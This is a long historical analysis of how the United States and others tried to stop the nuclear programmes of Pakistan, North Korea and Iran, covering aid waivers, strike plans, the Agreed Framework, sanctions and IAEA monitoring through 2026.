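
In January 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would put the nuclear issue "aside for the time being". Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". By April the CIA was reporting that Pakistani officials thought the United States had reconciled itself to their bomb.

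Ronald Reagan's administration offered Pakistan a multibillion-dollar package that included F-16 fighter-bombers. In December 1981 Congress let the president waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan if he judged aid to be in the national interest, and the resulting waiver lasted until autumn 1987. Building and running the plant no longer automatically ended aid, though Congress required that aid end if Pakistan tested a weapon.

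Reagan's officials argued that the aid would restrain Pakistan. In an April 1981 paper, the State Department reasoned that countries seek the bomb because they feel insecure, so a close security relationship would do more than any alternative to persuade Pakistan to forgo a test, or at least delay it. Three years later, the department's intelligence bureau added that Pakistan's dependence on American weapons gave the United States leverage. But the same bureau had warned in March 1981 that Pakistan "will not give up this program" whatever happened to relations.

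Leverage from aid also depends on being willing to withhold it. In 1982 officials argued over whether to fit Pakistan's F-16s with an advanced radar-warning system. Senior CIA officials warned that Pakistan might show it to China. Supporters of the sale replied that refusing would lose the United States its influence over the nuclear programme, and they won.

That spring, American intelligence had learned that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for a bomb. In July Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia. Zia first denied everything, then conceded in conversation that the information must be right, and later called it a "total fabrication" in writing. Walters thought Zia either did not know about the purchases or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

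In November, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises. When Zia visited the White House in December, Reagan set out four limits. Pakistan must not assemble or test a device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel outside them. The limits did not cover enrichment, which Pakistan was doing at Kahuta.

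### The five per cent limit

In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, the level that suits power reactors. This promise gave less assurance than it seemed to, because enriching uranium to that level takes more than half the work needed to reach weapons grade. Pakistan's only power reactor ran on natural uranium, so the country had little peaceful use for enriched uranium. The IAEA also had no right to enter Kahuta and check that Pakistan was keeping to the limit.

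American officials still wanted the promise in writing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes their disagreement about what to threaten if Zia broke it. The Pentagon preferred to say that a breach would have the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because vaguer words might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began to stockpile material for weapons.

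Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September that enrichment above 5 per cent would have the "same significance" as the activities he had ruled out in 1982. The limit became known in Washington as a red line, although the letter did not openly threaten to cut aid. Zia's reply in November left out the 5 per cent limit. Some White House staff wanted to delay a sale of Sidewinder missiles in response, but in March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

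The handling of a smuggling case also worried Adelman's agency. In the summer of 1984 customs agents in Houston caught a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, trying to export 50 krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. A plea bargain let him off with deportation. One of Adelman's senior officials thought that the State Department might have been reluctant to press the case for fear of upsetting Pakistan, and that the outcome sent "an erroneous signal that we are rather relaxed" about the country's weapons programme.

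### What counted as having a bomb

Congress responded in 1985 with two more laws. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to countries that illegally sought American goods for a nuclear explosive. For the second law, Senator Glenn and others wanted the president to certify each year that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon, which no president could honestly have done. The administration and its supporters won a weaker version, the Pressler amendment. It required the president to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American military aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its getting one (*22 USC 2375*).

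| Amendment | What ended aid | What happened with Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Importing enrichment technology without full safeguards | Cutoff in April 1979; waiver from December 1981 to autumn 1987; new waiver in January 1988 |
| Glenn (1977) | Importing reprocessing technology | Quiet suspension in September 1977; aid resumed after France cancelled the plant |
| Solarz (1985) | Illegally seeking US goods for a nuclear explosive | Reagan invoked and waived it in January 1988 |
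| Pressler (1985) | No presidential certificate that Pakistan lacked a device | Certificates through October 1989; cutoff in October 1990 |

The Symington amendment took effect when a country acquired the means to enrich uranium, years before it could have a weapon. The Pressler amendment took effect only when the president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. By then it would be too late to keep Pakistan from getting the material for one.

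### Adelman's objections

Adelman made his case in a secret memorandum of 16 June 1986, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986). He wrote that Pakistan had broken the 5 per cent promise, and that when American officials confronted Zia with the evidence, "he lied to us again". According to Adelman, Pakistan continued to produce highly enriched uranium and now had enough for one or more bombs. He argued that Zia had learned he could lie without consequences, because the United States had done no more than "jawbone".

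The memorandum also explained why the next certificate would be hard to justify. The administration had defined possession as having either an assembled device or all the parts needed to assemble one "in a short period of time". Having enough uranium for a device did not by itself meet that definition, but Adelman could not see how his agency would argue convincingly that Pakistan lacked a device or that aid was making one less likely.

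Adelman proposed that Reagan tell Pakistan's prime minister, who was due in Washington in July, that the US had halted all action on military sales while Reagan reviewed the nuclear issue. Adelman expected Zia to stop producing highly enriched uranium, partly because the aid was so valuable to him and partly because he already had some bomb-grade material. Adelman admitted that Zia might refuse, or might cut his help to the Afghan rebels to show independence.

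The State Department's briefing book for the visit contained only milder warnings. In it, the department also estimated that Kahuta could produce material for several bombs a year at full capacity, but maintained that Pakistan did not have one. On 27 October, Reagan's (1986) *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* certified both points that the law required.

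The argument reopened in July 1987, when customs officials arrested Arshad Pervez in a second smuggling case. He had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes four memoranda that Adelman wrote about Pakistan over the next four months. In the first he complained that the State Department's language to the Pakistani ambassador sounded like business as usual. He then argued to the State Department that Reagan should cut aid under the Solarz amendment and restore it only if Pakistan stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable limit on enrichment. In November he asked for less, proposing that Reagan invoke the law but put off the waiver decision until January. He also wanted Reagan to delay the yearly certificate in the meantime, so that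 Zia would not know whether the aid was safe.

State Department officials opposed a quick response because they feared "weakening the President's hand" in talks with the Soviet Union about leaving Afghanistan. They argued that the Soviet government would have less reason to settle if American support for Pakistan looked shaky. Still, in August, Under Secretary Michael Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said the United States would have to accept his word.

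On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and other charges, and the same day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The State Department's intelligence chief wrote that the purchasing network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 the president invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it at once. Reagan (1988) argued in *White House Statement on the Continuation of Military Aid to Pakistan* that cutting aid would damage American strategy, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to restrain the programme. Congress renewed the Symington waiver for 30 months, rather than the six years the administration had requested.

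Norman Wulf, acting director of the agency after Adelman left, warned in December 1987 that the relationship with Pakistan would probably not outlast the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed restraint. Soviet troops finished withdrawing in February 1989. That October, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989) repeated Reagan's certificate almost word for word. Some officials later said they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed several of the old red lines.

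In October 1990 President Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the United States suspended aid and arms sales (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Twenty-eight F-16s that Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered in 1995, according to Pressler (1995). The clearest difference from earlier years was that the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. New intelligence may have contributed to the change, but Pakistan had already been enriching uranium to weapons grade for at least four years.

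### India's plans to attack Kahuta

India had more to fear from a Pakistani bomb than the United States did, and its leaders considered using force. In June 1979 Desai told the American ambassador that if Pakistan tested a bomb, or was ready to, he would act at once "to smash it". CIA analysts thought India would not consider air strikes until Pakistan was about to produce a bomb or could store the material beyond reach.

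Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 made an attack look more practical. Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta* cites WPS Sidhu, an Indian security scholar, as saying that the Indian Air Force studied a strike on Kahuta that year. American analysts believed that India was preparing options for destroying Pakistan's nuclear facilities but that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had not decided to use them, according to the NonPro Archive's *India's Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (2023). The planned F-16 sale led some Indian defence officials to wonder whether to strike before the aircraft arrived.

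The evidence for a joint plan with Israel is weaker. Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base* reports a book's claim that Indian officers secretly visited Israel in February 1983 to buy equipment for jamming Kahuta's air defences. In MyInd's *‘Shame Indira didn’t approve’*, the former CIA officer Richard Barlow says he heard about a joint plan, but he was out of government at the time and had no part in it. According to Asianet Newsable, the CIA files do not confirm that the operation had political approval or show how close India came to carrying it out.

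India had several reasons to hold back. Kahuta was well defended, China might side with Pakistan, India could expect severe criticism abroad, and Pakistan could retaliate against Indian nuclear sites. In the book's account, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission met his Indian counterpart in Vienna in the autumn of 1983 and told him that if India hit Kahuta, Pakistan would hit Trombay, the Indian nuclear research centre next to Bombay. Such an attack could have left radioactive contamination beside one of India's largest cities. After the threat, India put its plans on hold.

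American analysts disagreed about how likely an Indian attack was. In February 1984 the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it improbable, but in August another intelligence report called it a "near-term possibility" that would probably lead to full-scale war. In September officials drafted an offer for the ambassador to take to Zia, under which the United States would help to discourage or deter an attack if Pakistan moved towards safeguards. It is not known whether he delivered it. The United States was by then arming Pakistan with fighters and missiles that would increase India's losses in an attack.

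### Whether the United States could have stopped it

The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), calls Pakistan's strategy in these years "sheltered pursuit". A state using it builds a bomb while a major power that needs its help tolerates the programme or shields it from others. The major power may openly object to the bomb, but it values something else more. The state has to avoid embarrassing its protector and finish before the protector's needs change, but it does not have to hide everything. Zia repeatedly promised not to "embarrass" the American government, and by 1990 Pakistan had the material for a weapon.

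American intelligence agencies, customs officers and diplomats followed Pakistan's purchases closely, confronted Zia and kept trying to block exports. Critics often say that the United States looked the other way, which is misleading about them but fairer as a description of how the White House used the law. Officials knew that full disclosure of Pakistan's work would make the certificates impossible to sign, and they worked to prevent a public controversy that might force Congress to end aid.

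Reagan's officials could argue that they had no workable way to stop the programme. Pakistan wanted the bomb because it feared India, which had defeated it in 1971 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The 1979 aid cutoff had not stopped construction. In 1985 the CIA predicted that a new cutoff would lead Zia to speed up weapons work and reduce his help in Afghanistan, and might even bring him down. The 1990 cutoff did not make Pakistan give up the bomb either.

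Neither the 1979 cutoff nor the 1990 one was a good test of what the aid of the 1980s could have achieved. Pakistan stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in 1979, compared with billions and its best combat aircraft a few years later. By 1990 it already had the uranium. The most promising time to threaten the larger package was between 1982 and 1985, but the administration never carried out an explicit threat over enrichment.

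Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon during the years of aid, and a test was the one step that would clearly have ended the aid. But Pakistan had less need to test than most countries, so its restraint may not show that firm threats worked. It had a Chinese design, and in 1985 American energy experts thought it could have "high confidence" in a weapon without exploding one. Shahi told the Americans in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability "lies in its possession, not in its use".

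A firmer policy might have limited Pakistan's stock of weapons-grade uranium, but the record gives little reason to think it would have closed Kahuta. Adelman himself hoped only to halt further production by 1986, and he wrote that the United States might have to back down from his threat if Zia refused. He assumed it would not want to end aid and harm its interests in Afghanistan, and Zia could assume the same.

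## North Korea: the cost of a war and the failure of a deal

North Korea had been an enemy of the United States since the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and the United States did not need its help as it had needed Pakistan's during the Afghan war. In 1994 American officials were ready to risk another war to keep North Korea from making plutonium at Yongbyon. They had planned an air strike and expected it to work, but held back because North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul or invading the South. Instead they signed a deal that stopped plutonium production there for eight years. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after the deal collapsed.

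### The refused inspections

The Soviet Union began training North Korean nuclear scientists in 1956 and supplied a research reactor in 1965. North Korea called its first nuclear research centre the "furniture factory", according to a chapter of *Going Critical* that Brookings (2016) put online. The book is a history of the crisis by former American officials Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci.

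President George H. W. Bush's administration suspected in the early 1990s that North Korea might negotiate in bad faith, but still thought talks were the best option, as documents from the National Security Archive (2017) show. Even Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, rejected the use of force.

The dispute became a crisis after IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to visit two sites they suspected of holding waste from the separation, but North Korea said these were military sites and refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. After talks with American diplomats, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. It still did not give the inspectors the access they wanted.

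In the spring of 1994 North Korea prepared to unload the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. By measuring rods from known positions in the reactor, inspectors could have worked out how long the fuel had been there, and so whether operators had secretly replaced an earlier load in 1989. North Korea began unloading in May without letting inspectors select rods to measure. According to a State Department brief of 19 May, held in a U.S. Department of Defense file, Defense Secretary William Perry was already describing a "near-term crisis". In early June the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that the agency could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from the fuel.

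### The plan to strike Yongbyon

Perry had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defence, later described it to the Senate in *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003). American forces would use precise conventional weapons to destroy the reactor, bury the plutonium under the wreckage and knock out the other plants needed to make plutonium. The planners were confident that the strike would not send a radioactive cloud downwind, even if the reactor was running. Carter thought it would have set the programme back "many years". The strike would have used cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017).

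The strike could not have reached any plutonium that North Korea had already separated from earlier fuel, possibly enough for one or two bombs, because no outsider knew where it was. But almost all the known plutonium production was at one site, and most of the plutonium was still inside the fuel rods.

In a newspaper article quoted in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002), Perry and Carter also recalled plans to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops "for the war that probably would have followed". In *William Perry*, a 2003 interview with the American documentary series Frontline, Perry explained that he had put the strike plan aside without rejecting it. The United States would first seek UN sanctions and send more troops to South Korea.

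Sanctions and reinforcements both risked starting a war. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and threatened to turn Seoul into a sea of flames. Perry believed that reinforcements would greatly reduce American and South Korean losses if war came, but sending them might also have prompted North Korea to attack first. North Korean officers had watched the United States spend months gathering an army before it attacked Iraq in 1991. They told American officials, "We will not give you time to collect troops around Korea to attack us," according to a record released by the National Security Archive (2013).

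On 16 June, Perry was presenting three options for reinforcement to President Bill Clinton when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. The country's leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter he would halt the work at Yongbyon if the United States offered him a different kind of reactor, and Clinton chose to negotiate.

### What a war would have cost

The best-known casualty estimate comes from *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. As iNFOnews reports it, the Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war. Oberdorfer writes that military leaders gave Clinton these figures at the White House in May 1994. The figures include both dead and wounded but exclude civilians and North Koreans, whose losses would also have been enormous. Another prediction from the time, in The Independent, was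 20,000 American casualties in a war of two or three months.

These are estimates for a full-scale war, so the expected losses from the strike depended on how likely it was to start one. If the chance of war was one in ten, the Pentagon's figures imply about 54,000 American and South Korean military casualties on average. Perry thought war was much more likely than that. He considered it "quite likely" that North Korea would respond with military action, which might include an invasion.

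Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korea's longest-range guns and rockets. Around 1998, after years of economic collapse in the North, American officials still believed that its 10,000 artillery pieces could do "enormous damage on Seoul", according to a paper in the National Security Archive. The guns helped deter an attack on Yongbyon even though North Korea would have lost the war. American aircraft could destroy a few large plants in a night, but they could not destroy thousands of scattered guns before many had fired, and the first victims would have been the people of an American ally.

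The South Korean government was afraid of war. Its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," according to a cable released by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry answered that the allies would neither start a war nor invite one by being weak.

North Korea tried to keep this fear alive. John Cushman, a retired general who had commanded American and South Korean troops, writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Military Options in Korea's End Game* that whenever the United States seemed to be considering force, North Korea threatened drastic action and tried to make an invasion of the South believable. Some American commanders made it easier for North Korea to do this. In December 1993 the head of the US Air Force told the press that he could not say whether the allies would stop an invasion before it reached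 Seoul.

One former official interviewed by Frontline thought the United States could have warned North Korea that attacking the South would mean the end of the regime, then struck Yongbyon and left it to decide whether to attack. Perry's view that North Korea's leaders were ruthless but not suicidal gives this argument some support, because leaders who want to survive have good reason to accept the loss of a reactor. But they would have had to believe, while bombs were falling, that the Americans would stop at Yongbyon. Perry told North Korean officials that his greatest fear was a war caused by miscalculation.

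### The Agreed Framework

Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two much larger reactors and leave the 8,000 fuel rods in storage. In return, a group of countries led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors there, at a cost of about $4 billion. Light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, and are harder to use for making weapons material. The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime and move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

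The order of the steps was meant to protect both sides by letting each hold something back. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced, and it would dismantle Yongbyon only as they neared completion. The United States would not deliver the main nuclear parts until North Korea had satisfied the inspectors. But this order also meant that the most important promises were not due for years.

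The NPT allows a member to separate plutonium under inspection, but the Framework barred North Korea from doing so. Ashton Carter recalled that when North Korean negotiators asked why they could not separate plutonium as Japan did, the Americans replied, "Because you pose a special threat to international security." An inspected reprocessing plant would still have left North Korea with a stock of plutonium that it could turn into bombs after expelling the inspectors.

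IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and used seals and cameras to check that the plants remained shut, while an American team packed the fuel rods into canisters. These measures worked well at the frozen plants, but nobody regularly looked for secret plants elsewhere. The old dispute over North Korea's past plutonium production also continued. The IAEA (1996) reported "no progress" on preserving the information it needed to check that production. In 1997 an IAEA official told American auditors that North Korea still had not fully accepted safeguards.

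Carter estimated in 2003 that, without the freeze, North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium. The small reactor would have supplied only a minority of this, with about six bombs' worth in the stored rods and roughly eight more from another eight years of operation. Most of the fifty must come from the two larger reactors, so the estimate assumes that North Korea would have finished them and kept them running, though it might have fallen behind schedule, as nuclear builders often do. Even so, the freeze prevented at least a dozen bombs' worth if North Korea would otherwise have kept the small reactor going. It also had a lasting effect, because the unfinished reactors decayed and North Korea never completed them.

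### How the deal came apart

The Framework was an agreement between governments, so the US Senate never voted on it. Many members of Congress called it appeasement. Perry told Frontline that Congress would never have accepted a peace agreement or diplomatic relations, and that the State Department gave up trying. In the first year Perry had to take $10 million to $15 million from a Pentagon emergency fund to pay for the fuel oil, and Congress criticised him for it. The new reactors also fell years behind schedule. The target for the first reactor was 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

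In August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and opponents of the deal in the United States and Japan tried to end its funding. Clinton asked Perry to review the whole policy. Perry considered trying to bring down the North Korean government, but he saw no sign that pressure would work and expected the country to have bombs long before the government fell. His *Perry Report* (1999) stressed that no American policy could succeed unless South Korea agreed with it. In May 1999 he and Carter went to Pyongyang and offered better relations in return for a verified end to the nuclear and missile programmes.

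North Korea took small steps, suspending long-range missile tests and letting Americans inspect a mountain where they suspected secret nuclear work. By late 2000 the two governments were close to a wider agreement, but they had not settled how to verify it or whether North Korea would be paid for giving up missile exports. Clinton had time for one last big negotiation and chose the Middle East. Wit, who had worked on the Framework at the State Department, judged that year in *Clinton and North Korea* that the Framework had kept North Korea from building an arsenal but that neither side had fully carried it out.

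President George W. Bush took office in 2001 and began another review. In January 2002 he called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". That October an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about their secret enrichment programme. The Americans understood them to admit it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The allies stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras, as the IAEA recorded in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). North Korea expelled the inspectors the same month. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, counting the notice it had served in 1993 toward the period the treaty required.

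North Korea restarted the reactor and removed the fuel rods. When Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, his hosts showed him the empty storage pool and a jar of what they called newly separated plutonium. On 9 October 2006 North Korea set off a nuclear explosion with less than a twentieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

### Who broke it?

Critics of the deal argue that North Korea cheated and that paying it again would reward blackmail. Under the Framework, North Korea committed to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme broke that promise and opened another route to the bomb while the United States was paying to close the first. "It was pretty clear that we were being blackmailed," the Pentagon adviser Richard Perle says in Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*. The centrifuges that Hecker saw in 2010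 made it hard to claim that the accusation was invented, but they do not show how far the work had gone by 2002.

Defenders of the freeze reply that Bush gave up control of an immediate danger over a more distant one. Carter told senators in February 2003 that the enrichment effort was years from producing much material, while the rods leaving Yongbyon would yield about six bombs within months. Perry thought that, until the oil stopped, both sides could have continued with the Framework. The United States had also failed to keep its promises on diplomatic relations, and North Korea cited American failures as its reason for developing other options. Perry did not accept that excuse, because North Korea was still getting "a pretty good deal".

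Both accounts fit the evidence. North Korea was cheating on enrichment, and the United States and its allies gave it an occasion to restart plutonium production as well by ending the oil shipments. The defenders have the better case on the immediate consequences, since the plutonium from the frozen rods was available years before North Korea revealed a working enrichment plant. It is much less certain that a more patient American policy would have kept North Korea from the bomb for good. Perry himself thought in 2003 that the North's leaders might already have decided to build an arsenal whatever anyone offered.

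### A strike became more dangerous every few years

The fuel rods were the best target in 1994 because everyone knew where they were. Once North Korea had moved them, a strike could destroy the plants but not the plutonium. In February 2003, Perry said the United States had "months, not years" before North Korea passed a point of no return. Bush was about to invade Iraq, and South Korea's incoming president favoured reconciliation with the North. Perry could not remember the United States and South Korea being further apart, and he did not think the United States could credibly threaten force without South Korea.

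| Year | What an American strike could have reached | How North Korea could have retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Plutonium plants and about six bombs' worth of plutonium in fuel rods | Artillery and invasion; perhaps one or two bombs |
| Early 2003 | The same plants, with the rods already leaving | Artillery and invasion; perhaps one or two bombs |
| Late 2006 | The plants, but not the separated plutonium | Artillery, plus a few nuclear devices of doubtful reliability |
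| Late 2017 | Known plants and missile bases, but not hidden ones | Artillery, plus nuclear weapons and missiles with the range to reach the United States |

In June 2006 Perry and Carter did call for an attack, urging Bush in *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy* (2006) to destroy a long-range missile that North Korea was fuelling for a test. Unlike the plutonium, which was out of reach, the missile stood in the open. Bush did not attack, and the missile failed soon after launch in July. North Korea carried out its nuclear test three months later.

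By 2017 Perry opposed a strike, at least until diplomacy had been tried again. He expected North Korea to respond with conventional weapons and feared that it would use nuclear ones if it began to lose. He said such a war could cause casualties approaching those of the First or Second World War, even if China and Russia stayed out.

### Sanctions, talks and China

In August 2003 China brought North Korea, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia together for the Six-Party Talks. Two years later North Korea promised in a joint statement to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The US Treasury had just accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the bank froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested its bomb a year later. The Security Council responded with sanctions.

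The talks resumed, and in 2007 North Korea shut the reactor for a second time, again in exchange for fuel oil and other concessions. In 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. But it would not agree to let inspectors take samples and look for undeclared work, which might have revealed its past plutonium production and its centrifuges. The talks ended that December, with North Korea still holding its plutonium and its weapons. When the Security Council condemned a rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and it tested a second bomb in May.

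Sanctions had little chance of forcing North Korea to give in unless China joined in fully. China supplies most of North Korea's oil and accounts for the great bulk of its trade. It opposes North Korea having nuclear weapons, but it fears the country's collapse more, because that could send refugees across the border, put nuclear weapons in the hands of rival factions and bring American troops up to the Chinese frontier. The first Bush administration already judged China unlikely to threaten the regime's survival, and Perry said in 2017 that the United States had never secured the cooperation it needed.

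China therefore voted for many sanctions while keeping North Korea's economy from collapsing. The toughest measures, in 2016 and 2017, banned North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and limited its oil imports. They hurt the economy, and at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, asked President Donald Trump to lift most of them in return for closing plants at Yongbyon. Trump refused, partly because North Korea had other enrichment plants. By then it had carried out six nuclear tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

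### The programme in 2026

The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea, but it can still see a good deal, mainly from satellite images and photographs in state media. Workers began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and had largely finished its exterior by June 2025, according to CSIS, an American research institute. That month the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, reported that the building resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. A year later, state media showed Kim Jong Un inside the new plant.

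The IAEA reported in August 2026 that the new enrichment building at Yongbyon has room for up to 28 cascades of centrifuges on two floors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. An annex at Kangson appeared to have started operating in January. In November Grossi announced that North Korea had also finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in about six weeks. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) adds that the old plutonium reactor was probably still running and that a newer light-water reactor had been operating since April. North Korea may have another enrichment plant at Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

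Outsiders are much less sure how much the plants produce. Grossi told reporters in April that the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a British group that studies treaty verification, that the Yongbyon and Kangson plants could together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about 13 bombs. The old reactor adds only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

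Grossi puts the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (The Washington Times, 2026). In 1994 the United States considered war to stop North Korea from getting enough plutonium for about six. The Security Council's sanctions remain in place, and in September 2026 the IAEA's members passed another resolution expressing "growing concern". Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, replied that North Korea's status as a nuclear power was "absolute".

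## Iran: a disputed civilian programme, watched for 23 years and then bombed

Pakistan never joined the NPT and North Korea withdrew from it, but Iran is still a member. After Natanz was exposed in 2002, much of what foreign governments watched Iran build was of a kind the treaty permits, and inspectors measured its enriched uranium until Israel attacked in June 2025. Iran had also run a secret weapons programme and lied about it. Other governments responded with talks, sanctions, sabotage and a deal. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran, American intelligence still judged that it had not decided to build a weapon.

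### Lawful and suspect work

American doubts about Iran's nuclear intentions began before the Islamic Republic. In the 1970s the United States helped the Shah, then a close ally, with a civilian nuclear programme. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) quotes a 1974 estimate in which American analysts had "no doubt" that Iran would follow if countries such as India went on to develop weapons.

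Ten days before the bombing, Iran's diplomats in Vienna restated their country's case in a note to the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They cited the right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT and a religious decree against nuclear weapons by the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They also said, correctly, that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent and that inspectors were monitoring the material. But the Article IV right covers only peaceful purposes, and the commercial case for enrichment was weak because Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station, which opened at Bushehr in 2011.

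Iran's secrecy did not always breach its agreement with the IAEA. When the exile group exposed Natanz, the agreement required Iran to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so Iran could build the halls without declaring them. But in 2003 the agency found that Iran had failed to report nuclear material, and how and where it had used that material. By November 2004 the agency was describing a "pattern of concealment".

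According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the country's suspected weapons work began in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s an official named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was running it under a project called the AMAD Plan. In 2002 and 2003 Iranian engineers developed detonators that could fire within a millionth of a second of each other, as an implosion bomb requires. Iran stopped the project in late 2003 and cleaned out the workplaces. Iranian officials denied that the plan had ever existed and told the IAEA that the detonators were for conventional uses.

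The IAEA concluded that Iran once had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. Esfandiari (2015) reported in *IAEA Report Concludes Iran Did Basic Work To Develop Nuclear Weapon* that the work had not gone beyond planning and basic experiments, and that some of it continued until 2009. In December 2015 the agency's board closed the matter as part of that year's nuclear deal.

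In 2018 Israel published documents that its spies had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors later found particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had not declared, which Iran blamed on sabotage. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from that programme at a fourth site, Turquzabad, until 2018, and inspectors do not know where it went.

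### An option without a decision

In 2005 American analysts judged that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons. Two years later they judged that it had halted its weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Publishing the new estimate then weakened that pressure. President George W. Bush noted that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. In Treverton's account, the estimate's opening words also seemed to undercut any argument for military action. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger questioned the explanation for the halt and thought Iran might have stopped because the United States had just invaded two of its neighbours.

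Treverton mainly criticises the published judgements for never explaining that the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb, since designing the weapon was a well-understood engineering task. Iran was continuing to install centrifuges, and the analysts still thought it would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. They also warned that only a political decision could keep Iran from eventually building one, and that Iran could reverse such a decision.

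This was hedging, and it gave opponents no obvious moment to act. Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, examined the problem in 2025, when an attack looked possible. A government that waits for a nuclear test before attacking risks nuclear retaliation. One that waits until the other side almost has enough material for a bomb needs near-perfect intelligence. One that acts much earlier may bomb a peaceful energy programme. Sullivan concluded that a nuclear programme probably has no natural tipping point, so its opponents have to choose one.

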